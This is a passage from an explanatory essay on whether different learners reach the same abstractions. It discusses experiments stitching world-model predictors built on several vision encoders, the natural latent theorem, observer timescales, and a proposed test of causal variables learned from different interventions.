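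Predictors fed by three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) became more alike, but those fed by ResNet, an older type of network, remained different. Since every predictor had the same design, the difference must come from the features it received. The Platonic hypothesis may not apply to the models with ResNet, because it concerns capable models and these planned poorly, with a success rate of 0.30 in an environment called Wall.

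Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small networks to translate between them. The table shows how often the combined model reached its goal in two environments.

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
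| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The complete DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded 90% and 86% of the time in Wall, so joining them lost a good deal of their ability but kept much of it. The combination failed in Wall almost every time when MAE was the first half. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning there, since a translator cannot supply information that the first half never captured. Success in these tests shows that one model can use another's information. As with CKA, it does not show that the models use the same variables, because the translator can undo a change of variables.

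### Different sensors, scales and actions

If abstractions belong to the world, learners with different sensors should still find them, provided the sensors respond to the same things. The natural latent theorem supports this in a favourable case. Suppose Alice measures two chunks on the left of a gas and Bob measures two on the right. If the temperature is an exact natural latent for all four chunks, it is also one for any two of them, so Alice's and Bob's natural latents are functions of each other even though Alice and Bob share no observations. The essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the weaker claim that agents may learn from different sources and disagree about other things, as long as they agree about some shared observables. The theorem offers no guarantee without either shared observables or a latent that extends across both sets of sensors.

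The comparisons of vision and language models come closest to testing this. The models share more neighbours than chance would predict, which is some evidence for the realist, but with 256 images they still disagreed on about nine in ten. In the world-model experiment, every learner saw the same camera images and only the processing differed, yet that was enough to keep the models with ResNet from converging.

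None of the three positions gives reason to expect identical concepts from learners that work at different scales. Suppose random disturbances move a little heat between the four metal blocks from the discussion of near-decomposability. For an observer who compares the blocks at moments two time units apart, the approximate natural latent consists of the average temperatures of the two pairs, while for one who compares them hundreds of time units apart, it is only the overall average. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which whatever a system conserves over some period is a natural latent between its earlier and later states. The slower observer's concept is a function of the faster one's, so a realist can accept the two concepts as views of one structure. A defender of the descriptive position will reply that each observer's choice of interval determined which concept she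 formed.

The relational position differs most clearly from the other two on actions. The natural latent conditions concern predictions, not interventions. When the world contains two copies of a bit, $S$ is a natural latent whether a hidden source produced both copies or someone copied the second from the first. Alice and Bob could agree on $S$ and on every prediction but have different causal models, and so disagree about whether flipping the first copy would change the second.

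If the relational position is right, learners who act on a system differently, or see it disturbed differently, may settle on different variables or arrows. In the earlier examples, the best variables for the two masses depended on which springs varied, and the arrow in the urn depended on which actions were allowed. The network studies above provide no evidence for or against this prediction, because none of them gave learners different actions on the same system.

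An experimenter could test this by training several networks of different designs on film of the masses. The film would be the same for every network, except that half would see only the wall springs stiffen and half only the coupling spring. Every network would look for variables in which each change affects as few equations as possible. The experimenter would then check whether each learned variable matched a position or the sum, because neighbour overlap and CKA cannot distinguish them. The relational position predicts that networks that saw the same changes will learn the same variables, whatever their design. If the variables depended on design instead, that would favour the descriptive position. A realist would add a third group that saw every spring change and could use more than two variables, and would predict that those networks find the three springs.
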